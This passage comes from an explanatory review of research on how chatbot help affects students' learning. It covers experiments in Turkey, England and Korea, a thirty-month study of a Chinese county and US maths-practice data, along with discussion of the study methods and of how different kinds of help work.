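In the combined results, children who were given the solution rated their ability 0.32 points lower on a six-point scale than children who got no help. A hint lowered ratings almost as much, by 0.29 points. In the third experiment, the children chose between easy and hard versions of four more puzzles. Both groups that got help chose about 0.75 fewer hard ones on average than the group that got none. But they spent as long on an unsolvable puzzle as the others, so this study did not reproduce the loss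 of persistence that Leonard and colleagues found.

Sierksma and Brummelman's explanation is that children may stop trying if the adult who helped is still in the room, because they expect more help. In their experiments, the helper was not there in person. Children who give up after an adult takes over may therefore have learned to expect more help from that adult, rather than learned something about themselves. If so, persistence may depend partly on whether help is still available, as it usually is with a chatbot.

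The results have two weaknesses. The second experiment, held over video calls, found no effect on confidence or on the choice of hard puzzles. Sierksma and Brummelman attribute this partly to the pandemic, but they ran the successful first experiment during the pandemic too, in July and August 2020. The video calls are a better explanation. The comparison also favoured the children who got no help. The computer told them that a researcher thought they didn't need any, and this compliment may account for some of their confidence.

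About a quarter of the children who were given the solution later said they had received a hint or no help. Teenagers may be no more accurate when they report in surveys how much of their homework a chatbot did.

Four-year-olds are poor stand-ins for teenagers. A fifteen-year-old can tell that her father took over because he was late for work, and she can object. She can also keep working at something dull because she needs it for a course. Most importantly, she usually asks a chatbot for help, whereas the adults in these experiments stepped in uninvited. But teenagers could also be more sensitive to help. Sierksma and Brummelman note that from about age 10 to 12, children may become more likely to see help as a sign of low ability, especially once they reach a competitive secondary school. They call for studies from early childhood to adolescence because they can't tell from their own which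 tendency is stronger.

Leonard's co-author Allyson Mackey told The 74, an American education news site, that parents should wait until a child asks for help. But she criticised a parent who had let a nine-year-old spend hours trying to work out how to use a can opener, because frustrated children, especially young ones, are hard to re-engage.

### A proposal for chatbots, still untested

Fan, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence*, apply self-determination theory to chatbots. They argue that families and schools need not choose between unrestricted use and strict control. A mother following their advice might let her son use a chatbot to question his draft but not to write it. She would explain why and let him decide when to use it within that limit. She would also show him how to check its answers, then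 gradually help him less. His school would set rules for each kind of assignment and explain them. Fan and colleagues expect this approach to meet the theory's three needs and so lead students to use AI more thoughtfully and honestly.

The evidence comes mostly from older students. Of the 46 reviewed studies with original data, 35 sampled university students and only eight included anyone under 18. Two were experiments. In one study of younger people, Chinese middle-school students who discussed AI with their families agreed more strongly with ethical principles for using it, but this doesn't show that they followed those principles.

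None of the 46 studies measured support at home and at school in the same students, so Fan and colleagues set out three ways the two might combine. Suppose each alone would raise a score for responsible use by two points. Students with both would gain four points if the effects add up, more than four if each strengthens the other, and little more than two if either is enough. Fan and colleagues found no evidence that home and school support strengthen each other, though most current guidance assumes this. They propose a trial that compares guidance at home, guidance at school, both, and the usual practice, and that records what students actually do with AI instead of relying on self-reports.

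## What do classroom experiments show when teenagers can ask a chatbot?

Most of the studies that Fan and colleagues reviewed involved university students, so the few experiments in secondary schools are important evidence about teenagers. The best known took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Students practised maths with a chatbot, with a more restricted version of the same chatbot, or with only their books. All of them then took a test without help.

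### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran this trial with nearly a thousand students in ninth to eleventh grade. They reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. About fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions each, covering about 15% of the semester's maths. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and solved an example or two on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took a test without books, notes or laptops. Each test problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

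Only the practice period differed between groups. The school had assigned students to its regular classes at random, and the researchers kept each class on one kind of help for all four sessions. One group had the textbook and their notes. Another also had GPT Base, OpenAI's GPT-4 in a chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but ran on different hidden instructions.

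One eleventh-grade problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base's instructions contained this problem and told the model to tutor the student and follow the student's requests carefully. A student who typed "what is the answer?" would usually get a full solution. GPT Tutor's instructions prohibited this and told the model to ask what the student had tried, explain any mistake and begin with as small a hint as possible. They also contained the correct answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0), the steps to reach it, and mistakes that teachers expected, such as giving the slope as 2 instead of 2/3.

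The table gives average marks out of 100. Each chatbot group's figure is the average of the group with books plus the chatbot's estimated effect, adjusted for students' earlier grades.

| Help during practice | Practice problems | Test taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% but lowered test marks by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127% and had no detectable effect on test marks. The 17% loss is a small effect, about 0.2 SD, and looks large partly because everyone's marks were low. A simple comparison of averages, which Bastani and colleagues had preregistered, puts the loss at 3.5 marks (about 11%) rather than 5.4 (17%). Neither estimate is likely to be due to chance.

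Students who had used GPT Base did not notice the loss. In a survey after each test, they rated their learning and performance no lower than the group with books did. Those who had used GPT Tutor rated their performance higher than the group with books did, although the two groups' marks were the same. Both chatbot groups were also willing to give up more of their test time for a chatbot's help than the group with books was.

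### Were the students misled, or were they copying?

GPT Base often gave students bad maths, but this does not appear to explain their lower test marks. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right 51% of the time, and 42% of its answers used a faulty method. Yet students did not do detectably worse on a test problem when GPT Base tended to use faulty methods on the matching practice problem. The chatbot's arithmetic errors also lowered practice marks about as much as its faulty methods did. This suggests that many students were not following the working, because they would then have caught more of the arithmetic errors.

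Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying, and the chat records support this. In three of the four sessions, more than 60% of students' opening messages to GPT Base were either the pasted question or a request for the answer. By the fourth session, students using GPT Tutor most often opened with their own attempt at an answer.

The evidence of copying is convincing, but GPT Base's errors may also have contributed to students' lower test marks. In the same analysis, the estimated loss on the test was 3.5 marks where GPT Base always solved the practice problem correctly, with a margin of error that includes zero. Newer models rarely fail at school maths, so they might do less harm because students would be copying correct solutions. They might also do more, because students would have even less reason to think for themselves.

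It is also unclear which part of GPT Tutor prevented the loss. The tutor gave hints instead of answers, but it also had the teachers' solutions, so it made far fewer mistakes. Trials of other purpose-built tutors are a better guide to which features matter.

The trial probably encouraged copying, because practice marks counted towards students' grades. Homework often counts too, which makes the trial more relevant to ordinary school life, but the results might differ where practice doesn't count. The students were also fairly privileged: about three quarters had two parents with degrees, and 62% had private tutors. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Dolan (2026) reports that Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, had not expected the chatbot to do harm and thinks its long-term effects need much more research. Students took the test straight after practice, so the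 trial didn't measure how much they remembered in the following weeks.

### Why a test with the chatbot on cannot measure learning

If the researchers had collected only the practice marks, they would have reported that both chatbots were a great success. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, argue that much research on AI in education mistakes assisted performance for learning in this way. The two can differ even without AI, since a student who crams the night before an exam may do well but remember little of the material a month later.

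A chatbot widens the gap between a student's score and what the student knows, because it can substitute for knowledge the student doesn't have. As chatbots improve, assisted scores become a worse measure of what students can do alone. Suppose three students can solve three, six and eight problems out of ten on their own, and a chatbot can solve nine. If they all copy from it, they all score nine. If the weakest student then studies for a month and can solve six alone, he still scores nine with the chatbot, just as he would if he had forgotten everything.

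In a classroom experiment in Turkey, both chatbots narrowed the spread of marks during practice, but neither had a detectable effect on the spread of test marks. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought the weaker students were catching up.

When a chatbot solves practice problems for students, their assisted scores can rise and their unaided scores can fall. Students with only their books earned less than a third of the practice marks, but they had to recall a method and try it. A student who pasted the question into GPT Base got more marks without doing either.

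Some of the most favourable figures on AI and learning partly measure how well students perform with AI help. Yan and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 69 studies, which found that ChatGPT and similar tools improved students' academic performance by about 0.7 SD. They think this large effect probably reflects immediate success on tasks. Several of the studies let people use the chatbot during the assessment. In another study, undergraduates gave one another better feedback when an AI tool helped them, but the improvement shrank once the researchers removed the tool.

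If adults will always have chatbots, it is reasonable for schools to care about assisted performance on some tasks, and they could test how well students work with AI. But doing the maths is a different ability, and it still matters when students have a chatbot. GPT Base's users copied wrong answers that they could not or did not check. To measure learning, researchers have to remove the tool, preferably wait a few days, and compare the students with others who practised in a different way.

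### Asking questions or taking notes in English schools

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, met most of these conditions. In 2024 the team recruited 405 students aged 14 and 15 from seven schools in England, and analysed results from 344. Each student studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. The students didn't know they would be tested three days later.

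Every student studied one passage by asking a chatbot about it. For the other passage, one group took notes, while the second group took notes and could also use the chatbot. The researchers randomised the groups and the order of the passages. Because each student used two methods, they could compare students with themselves:

| Score three days later | Chatbot only (first group) | Notes only (first group) | Chatbot only (second group) | Chatbot and notes (second group) |
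|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from the passage, out of 20 | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Understanding, out of 12 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Free recall, out of 50 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The understanding questions required students to connect different parts of the passage or infer something it didn't state. Students scored higher on all three measures when they took notes than when they asked the chatbot. Doing both led to slightly higher scores on facts and understanding than using the chatbot alone, but these differences were only just statistically significant. It had no advantage on free recall.

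These students had no worksheet answers to copy, and most of them used the chatbot sensibly. Of their 4,929 messages, nearly half asked for background or a fuller explanation, such as why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela. Others asked for summaries or the meaning of a word. About a tenth were off-topic, and only six questioned whether the chatbot was trustworthy. So teenagers can learn less with a chatbot even when they aren't trying to avoid the work. When a student asks for five key points, she no longer has to decide what matters and put it into words, as she would when taking notes.

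Many students in the combined group also let the chatbot write their notes. About a quarter had notes that overlapped with its replies by more than 70%, and one in six had an overlap above 90%. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that students should question the chatbot, then close it and write their notes, but they haven't tested this.

Among students who had tried both the chatbot and plain notes, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes. They also rated the chatbot more helpful than notes for understanding and learning the text, much as students in the Turkish trial had overrated GPT Tutor. Half of the reasons students gave for preferring the chatbot alone to the chatbot with notes were that it did the work for them.

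The experiment does not show that the chatbot harmed learning, because no group simply read the passages. Chatbot users may have learned more than they would have from reading alone. Note-taking is also a demanding comparison, since earlier research had found it effective and students had more practice at it. About half often or always took notes when reading for school, while about 15% used a chatbot that often. The test covered only the passages, so a student who asked for Mandela's life story may have learned things it did not measure. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model, and students used it for at most 15 minutes.

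### Korean eighth-graders writing in English

Averages can hide differences between students who know enough to use help and those who don't. In *When Scaffolding Breaks*, Myung, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked at such differences in six eighth-grade English classes at a South Korean middle school. All 157 students used a writing assistant called WriteAid for two assignments of about three weeks each in 2024, and 133 agreed to share their data. The work included writing a 100-word paragraph about places to visit in their town.

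Students could type a sentence in Korean or a mixture of Korean and English, then work with the assistant to turn it into English. At the teacher's request, the assistant gave hints, explanations and questions instead of finished sentences. Two or three weeks after each assignment, students wrote on the same topic without help from the teacher or AI. The researchers sorted students into three levels by their marks on this later test, and read the messages of five students at each level for signs of confusion or annoyance.

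| Level in the later test | AI-assisted sentences correctly reproduced in it | Messages showing confusion or annoyance, per session |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65.8% | 3.8 |
| Middle | 37.8% | 12.2 |
| Low | 14.0% | 11.4 |

With the assistant, even the low group produced grammatical sentences 86% of the time, but a few weeks later they could rarely write those sentences correctly by themselves. This gap between assisted and unassisted work looks like the one in the Turkish trial, and it was widest for the students who most needed to learn.

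But the comparison between levels is partly circular, because a student who remembers her sentences gets a high mark, which puts her in the high group. Myung and colleagues could have avoided this by grouping students by their marks from before the assignment. The study also had no comparison class, so the low group might have remembered just as little if they had written their sentences with a dictionary or a teacher's help.

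In their messages, the strongest students often asked for a single word or checked whether something was right, while 23% of the weakest students' messages asked the assistant to supply all or part of a sentence. When it replied with a hint, the weakest students often answered "I don't know", and some demanded the right answer. Bjork's condition for desirable difficulties applies here, because a question about what should follow the verb is useful only to a student who knows roughly what could follow it. In the middle and low groups, 69% of the negative reactions came in the second half of the conversations, when students may have been tired of hints or running out of lesson time.

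WriteAid also spared the teacher from answering every spelling question, which left more time to walk around and check students' work. However, four or five of the 26 students still took most of the teacher's attention, and the quiet ones asked even less than before. The teacher used to notice when several students asked about the same thing, and would stop the class to explain it. This became harder when many of those questions went to the assistant. If teachers don't know where students got stuck, they can't give them the explanation they need afterwards.

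### How little evidence there is, and what the newest trials add

These three studies get so much attention partly because there are few others. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review published in March, found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence in a collection of more than 800 on AI relevant to schools. Strong causal evidence meant that a study's design could show whether AI caused the result. None of the 20 tested an AI tool for students in American schools, and very few tested one for teachers there. Much of the research involved adults, and some experiments lasted only 20 minutes.

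The review covered papers up to the autumn of 2025, and the number of papers has since grown quickly. In the November update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) count 1,686 papers in the collection, of which 52 have strong causal evidence, still only about 3%. Five of the new studies tested AI with American school students, but most of the new strong ones took place in colleges and universities. The collection consists mainly of papers posted before peer review, so it probably misses some journal articles.

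The newer results are less discouraging than the Turkish trial. In two studies, American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI. In one of them, students who used AI mainly to draft essays wrote better essays while they had it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote alone. Walker and colleagues suggest that what students ask a chatbot to do may explain why results differ. This is plausible, but the essay comparison was exploratory and cannot show that how students used AI caused the difference. The English experiment is another reason for caution, because those teenagers mostly asked for explanations and still learned less than they did from taking notes.

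The new trials in secondary schools mostly tested tools built for learning, and their results are mixed. American high-school students who used an interactive AI tool did better than students with a digital textbook, both immediately and several days later. Another trial in American schools found no significant overall improvement on a delayed test. Knowledge at Wharton's *How personalized AI tutors can help students learn* describes a later trial by some of the Turkish study's researchers. Students in that trial scored about 0.15 SD higher on a final exam when software chose the order of their problems. Both groups had the same AI tutor, so the result does not show whether having a tutor is better than having none.

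Few of the studies last long enough to show what happens as chatbot use becomes a habit. In the American studies that found that gains persisted, students took the follow-up tests between three days and a week later.

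## What happens to learning after months and years of ordinary use?

Classroom trials last a few hours or weeks, and the researchers choose the chatbot. Outside a trial, teenagers pick their own tools and decide how to use them. Riley (2026), in *The 50 Percent Problem*, recalls Laurence Holt's argument that the benefits of educational software often reach only the 5% of students who use it as intended. Chatbots, by contrast, attract users easily. Researchers studying how chatbots affect learning over a year or more have to rely on records of what students chose to do, which are harder to interpret than trial results.

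### Do heavy users score lower because of AI?

In 2025, PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, asked students about AI. Only 14% said they never or almost never used it for schoolwork, and fewer than 20% used it almost daily, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Students who used AI once or twice a week scored much like those who didn't use it, according to *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026). Students who used it daily had lower science scores, according to El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026), but the OECD warned that the results do not prove causation.

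The difficulty is selection, meaning that people who choose to do something already differ from people who don't. A boy who finds physics hard may ask a chatbot about it most nights. He scores below his classmates, but he would have scored below them without the chatbot too.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) compares a randomised result with a correlation from the same mathematics course at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers randomly gave 153 undergraduates early or late access to an AI system with a chatbot and a separate tool that commented on proofs students had already attempted. Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework than those with late access. On the next exam, taken without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, but the margin of error ran from 5.60 points lower to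 0.66 points higher.

Once everyone had access, less confident students used the chatbot more. A student one point higher on a seven-point confidence scale sent 39% fewer messages. After adjusting for confidence and the previous exam score, Chen and colleagues found that every additional 100 messages was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the next exam. They suspect that students were getting proof steps from the chatbot instead of practising them. They may be right, but a student who began to struggle after the previous exam would also have asked more questions and then done worse. The randomised comparison avoids this problem, and it found no clear harm.

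### Thirty months in a Chinese county

The most detailed long-run evidence on teenagers comes from a county of just over a million people in central China. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the county's secondary students. It uses 30 months of results from closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects, along with weekly homework marks. An online platform recorded when students opened and submitted each assignment. In June 2025, the students reported when they had first used generative AI. By then about 80% had used it, mostly through Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

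A plain comparison of users with non-users would run into selection. Comparing each user's marks before and after starting avoids that, but marks also change when exams get harder. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. It takes the change among students who started in a particular month and subtracts the change over the same period among students who never started:

effect = (users after − users before) − (never-users after − never-users before)

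The calculation for homework time is (45 − 64) − (64 − 64) = −19, or 19 minutes less per assignment. The table gives rounded results for six to ten months after students started. A mark of 100 is the average among students not using AI.

| Outcome | Users before | Users after | Never-users throughout | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework mark | 100 | 118 | 100 | +18 |
| Minutes per assignment | 64 | 45 | 64 | −19 |
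| Monthly exam mark | 100 | 80 | 100 | −20 |

The calculation gives the effect of AI only if, without AI, users' marks would have changed by the same amount as those of students who never used it. The loss in exam marks grew for about six months and then levelled off. It averaged 13% over all the months after students started using AI.

A 20% fall in average marks equals 1.4 SD, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. Averaging across subjects makes the fall look larger when measured in SDs. A student's strong and weak subjects partly cancel out, so students differ less in their overall averages than in any one subject, and the same percentage fall equals more SDs. In maths alone, marks fell by 22%, or 0.84 SD.

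That is still a very large effect for education. Strömberg and colleagues call their result comparable to the 17% loss in the Turkish trial, but that loss was only about 0.2 SD. In a randomised trial with 2,379 American undergraduates, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Months of copied homework could well do more damage than a few practice sessions or an optional tutor, but the difference is large enough to warrant a close look at Strömberg and colleagues' method.

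The 1.9 SD rise in homework marks is less surprising. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI raised performance by 1.67 SD during training but made no detectable difference on a test taken immediately afterwards without it.

Exam marks fell by 24% in lower secondary school and 17% in upper secondary. They fell by 27% on average in social sciences but only 9% in Chinese. The third of students with the best marks beforehand lost 24%, while the weakest third lost 16%, perhaps because strong students have more to lose when they stop practising.

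Teachers could miss a fall of this size because each usually sees only one subject, and a fall this large in a single subject is not so rare. It occurred in about 4% of monthly records for students who weren't using AI.

### The entrance exams

Two provincial exams matter much more to these students than the monthly ones. The Zhongkao, near the end of grade 9, sorts them into high schools, and the Gaokao, at the end of grade 12, decides college admission. Both cover several years of work, and outside experts set and mark them. Strömberg and colleagues estimate the losses in June 2025 as follows:

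| Exam | All AI users | Users who started at least two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Zhongkao | −7% | −24% |
| Gaokao | −7% | −18% |
| Monthly exam, grade 9 | −14% | −21% |
| Monthly exam, grade 12 | −11% | −14% |

The 24% and 18% figures in the paper's abstract therefore apply only to the earliest users. Strömberg and colleagues attribute the difference to what the exams cover. A ninth-grader who took up AI in January 2025 had already learned most of the Zhongkao material, so AI could harm little of that learning. The monthly exams test recent lessons, so marks on them fall sooner.

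The explanation is sensible, but the evidence for the larger figures is weaker. Few students were using AI by the middle of 2023. Because the ninth-graders had only one entrance-exam result and the twelfth-graders only two, Strömberg and colleagues could not check whether users' and never-users' scores on these exams had been changing in parallel. They used the last monthly exam before a student started using AI as the baseline. A second method, which compared users with non-users who had similar earlier marks, put the average loss at about 5%. The safer estimate is an average loss of 5% to 7%, which is still large, at roughly a third to a half of an SD.

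### Faster than anyone without AI

Strömberg and colleagues had no record of what students typed into their chatbots, so they inferred copying from how quickly students finished assignments. Students who didn't use AI generally spent at least 50 minutes on an assignment, and those who took longer got better marks on both homework and exams. More than half of the AI users took between 20 and 50 minutes. Their homework marks were about what chatbots score on similar questions, but their exam marks were very low.

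The paper counts AI users who spent less than 50 minutes on their homework as outsourcing it, and those who spent less than 45 minutes as outsourcing it fully. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% spent less than 50 minutes and 50% spent less than 45. Among users with above-average homework marks, higher homework marks went with lower exam marks, so a parent who checks only homework marks could be falsely reassured.

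Some users still spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment. They got higher homework marks than non-users who took as long, which suggests they were using AI. Their exam marks were about the same as those non-users' marks, so there is no sign that AI helped them learn. They were not simply the best students, because their exam marks had been average before they started using AI. Perhaps they worked through the problems and used the chatbot to check their work or explain things, and so kept most of the practice. Strömberg and colleagues do not treat the link with homework time as causal, since these students may also have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI. Light use could also be part of the explanation. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, compared with 30% for those who reported five hours or more.

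Lost time can't account for the whole fall in marks, because the users saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time. But they would have spent those hours on retrieval practice, which is more effective than most other study. Students who copied their weekend homework may also have copied other work. And a student who has not practised last week's algebra will find this week's lesson harder to follow, which would fit the gradual decline over six months.

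### How far can the causal claim be trusted?

Strömberg and colleagues tested several other explanations. Before students started using AI, their exam marks were within about 0.2% of never-users' marks and followed the same trend, so it is unlikely that users were weaker students or that their marks were already falling.

This doesn't rule out another change at the same time. A girl who loses interest in school in March might start copying her homework and stop revising that month. But only five students who weren't using AI saw their overall mark fall by more than 20% in six months, even in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone in the county used it. If sudden crises often cut marks by that much, there should have been many more such students.

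Teachers could also have changed their exams as more of the class took up AI, but the loss was about 23% on county-wide exams, where students in every school answer the same questions. Students who never used AI might have suffered if their classmates stopped working, but their marks did not depend detectably on how many classmates used AI.

The start dates are the weakest part of the study. Teachers told students to look up the day they had registered with each app, but nobody checked that they did. Strömberg and colleagues consider two kinds of error. If the dates students gave were too late, their marks would have started falling before the reported date, and they didn't. Dates that were too early would only make the loss seem to build more slowly. A third kind is more troublesome. A boy whose marks slumped in spring 2024 may remember that as the time he began relying on AI. His marks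 would then fall just after the reported date and not before it, whatever had caused the slump.

Some of the dates are also hard to believe. One group said they had started in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, and China blocked ChatGPT anyway. Yet the estimated loss after five months of use was largest in early 2023, when chatbots were least capable, and shrank from about 25% then to about 16% by June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers may have adapted, but students may also have remembered recent dates more accurately. Anyone who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started before Doubao launched in August 2023, so the 24% and 18% losses on the entrance exams depend on the most doubtful dates.

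The records are also tidier than school life usually is. Teenagers fall ill, move house and copy from friends, yet almost no non-users saw their marks collapse, and few of them finished homework in under 50 minutes. The family incomes also look wrong. About half the families are recorded as having less than 500 yuan (some 70 dollars) a month, in a county with a yearly output of nearly 6,000 dollars per person. The finding that users and never-users had similar incomes is therefore not very reliable.

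The study's marks and homework times come from school systems rather than memory, and students who reported more use lost more. This makes it good evidence that heavy chatbot use went with poor exam results among students in this county with similar starting points. Copying is the most likely reason. The exact size of the loss is much less certain, and a study in another county that took start dates from the apps' own logs would help measure it.

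### Ten years of maths problems in the United States

Students don't always admit to using AI. In a philosophy course with 70 undergraduates, more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes that result and avoids self-reports by analysing ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths practice program that more than four million students use each year.

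The study compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem about mixtures or speeds into a chatbot in seconds. A graph problem is harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. A change in the curriculum or in students' general ability should affect both kinds of problem, whereas copying from a chatbot should mainly affect the word problems.

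After the release of ChatGPT, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by about 3.35% per quarter relative to graph problems, which compounds to 31.3% over eleven quarters. The fall was 26.9% among college students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders.

The researchers compared supervised and unsupervised sittings of a placement test for new college students. The time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when they took the test unsupervised, but did not change when they were supervised. If students had become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker in both settings.

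To measure knowledge, Rismanchian and colleagues used extra questions that the program assigned at random. Under supervision, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students used to get a question right, a drop of that size would leave about 53%. The margin of error is wide, ranging from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. Without supervision, the same relative odds rose by 85%.

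Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is the only explanation they can identify that fits the whole pattern. Their case is strong for the unsupervised results but weaker for the loss of knowledge. Students may be using AI on unsupervised tests while their skill at word problems declines for some other reason. Word problems require reading, for example, and the OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use reading skills and learning* (2026) describes declining reading skills among 15-year-olds. Weaker readers would do worse on word problems even if they had never used a chatbot.

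The study also had no direct data on AI use, and the students who took the placement test were not the high-school students whose practice had sped up. Four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

The two studies differ on age. In China, younger students lost more, while in the US, high-school students changed their habits much more than middle-schoolers. Teachers in the Chinese county said that high-school students had more supervised work, and Rismanchian and colleagues suppose that older American students have less oversight than younger ones. Differences in supervision could therefore explain both patterns, though neither study measured supervision.

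### A Canadian warning and two results without a loss

In October 2026, a McGill University professor warned that chatbots were hurting Canadian teenagers' education. MobileSyrup's *AI chatbots hurt Canadian teens' education, says McGill prof* (2026) refers to a new study and says that growing reliance on AI is causing teenagers to score worse on academic tests. To support that causal claim, the study would need to separate the effect of relying on AI from whatever led some teenagers to rely on it more. Otherwise, it would add little to the PISA comparison.

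Other researchers have found no loss. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compared courses by how easily AI could do their work. In its main estimate, grades rose by 0.039 of a grade point more in the courses most exposed to AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, course grades can reflect how well students do with AI's help as well as what they have learned.

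*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance*, by Huntington-Klein, offers a more direct challenge. ChatGPT activity drops in summer, when schools close, and it drops most where students account for much of the use. Huntington-Klein used the drops in 2023 and 2024 to identify areas with heavy educational use, and found no meaningful effect on average high-school test scores in either direction. This method doesn't depend on students' memories or on which individuals chose to use AI.

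The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Few students in the Chinese county used AI at first, so Strömberg and colleagues estimate that by June 2024 it had lowered the average mark across all students by only 3.4%, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap between areas with heavy and light use would be smaller still, because students in both use ChatGPT. By June 2025, the estimated loss in the county had reached 9.9%. If other places followed the same course, Huntington-Klein's method should detect a loss in test scores from 2025 onwards.

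## Which forms of help weaken later skill and effort?

In the Chinese county, students who used AI but still spent about an hour on each assignment did as well in exams as students who never used it, while AI users who finished much faster did far worse. Both groups of AI users had access to much the same chatbots, so they probably asked for different things. It may therefore be more useful to ask which kinds of help leave people less able, or less willing, to carry on alone than to ask whether AI harms learning. Most experiments on this question involve adults.

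### The assistance dilemma

In a 2007 review, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study computer tutors, described the assistance dilemma, which is the choice between giving help and withholding it. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, which summarises their view, describes this choice as central to the long dispute between people who want more direct instruction and those who want more discovery. Koedinger and Aleven do not expect either side to win. They propose describing help along several dimensions and finding the best level on each for a particular goal and student. This fits the evidence that worked examples help novices more than advanced students.

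Four features of a chatbot's help seem to matter most: how much of the solution it gives, when it comes, who starts it, and whether it replaces the skill being learned or some other part of the task.

Suppose a fourteen-year-old has this homework problem. One gym charges $20 to join and $15 a month, and another charges nothing to join and $19 a month. After how many months will they have cost the same? Her class is learning to turn situations into equations, so the step she most needs to practise is writing 20 + 15m = 19m, where m is the number of months. The rest is short: 20 = 4m, so m = 5. Someone could help her in at least five ways:

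| Help | What she gets | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A question about which costs grow each month and which don't | Nearly everything |
| Hint | A suggestion to write down each gym's total cost after m months | Write both totals, set them equal and solve |
| Feedback | After she writes 20m + 15 = 19m, a question about which price she pays only once | Find her mistake, correct it and solve again |
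| Worked example | A full solution to a similar problem about two phone plans | Work out how the problems match and adapt the method |
| Answer | The equation, the working and "5 months" | Copy it |

The timing of feedback also matters. Her mistaken equation gives m = −15, and a gym membership can't last a negative number of months. If feedback comes as soon as she has written the equation, she loses the chance to notice this and find the mistake herself, which she might do if nobody commented for a minute.

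If a father helps his teenage daughter before she asks, she may conclude that he thinks she can't do it, as Dutch children seem to have done when a researcher gave them solutions they hadn't requested. She usually asks a chatbot for help herself, which avoids that problem, but she also decides how much help she gets.

The fourth dimension depends on the purpose of the lesson. If she speaks Spanish at home, a chatbot could translate the question, and she would still have to write the equation. In an English lesson, the same translation would replace practice in the skill she was there to learn.

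VanLehn (2007) describes a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which young children learned to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to take the next step. Three tutors mostly showed the child how to put everything together and then asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". But tutors may show more to children who are already doing badly, and these children were much younger than teenagers.

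### When the student decides how much help to get

Educational psychologists distinguish instrumental help-seeking, in which a student wants just enough help to continue by herself, from executive help-seeking, in which she wants somebody else to finish the work. A student who asks why the $20 isn't multiplied by m is seeking instrumental help, and one who pastes in the whole question is usually seeking executive help.

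Many older computer tutors offered hints in a fixed order, from vague to specific, to encourage instrumental help-seeking. The last one, called the bottom-out hint, told the student what to type. Some students clicked through the earlier hints without reading them so they could get the answer, which researchers call hint abuse. Others avoided hints even when they were stuck.

The designers of Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs used in hundreds of schools, responded by making students wait before they could see the last hint. They reasoned that a delay would discourage unnecessary requests and so improve learning. In the mid-2000s, researchers who tried a similar delay in another tutor knew of no earlier study that had tested this idea.

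Most general-purpose chatbots don't require the clicking, because a student can get the answer with her first message. If a chatbot withholds the answer, students can try to get it by asking repeatedly, as some of the Korean eighth-graders did. A hint therefore helps only if the student uses it to work out the answer herself.

### Three experiments on giving up

A person who relies on being given answers might lose some willingness to try as well as some skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three randomised experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 US adults through a research website and paid them a fixed amount, however well they did.

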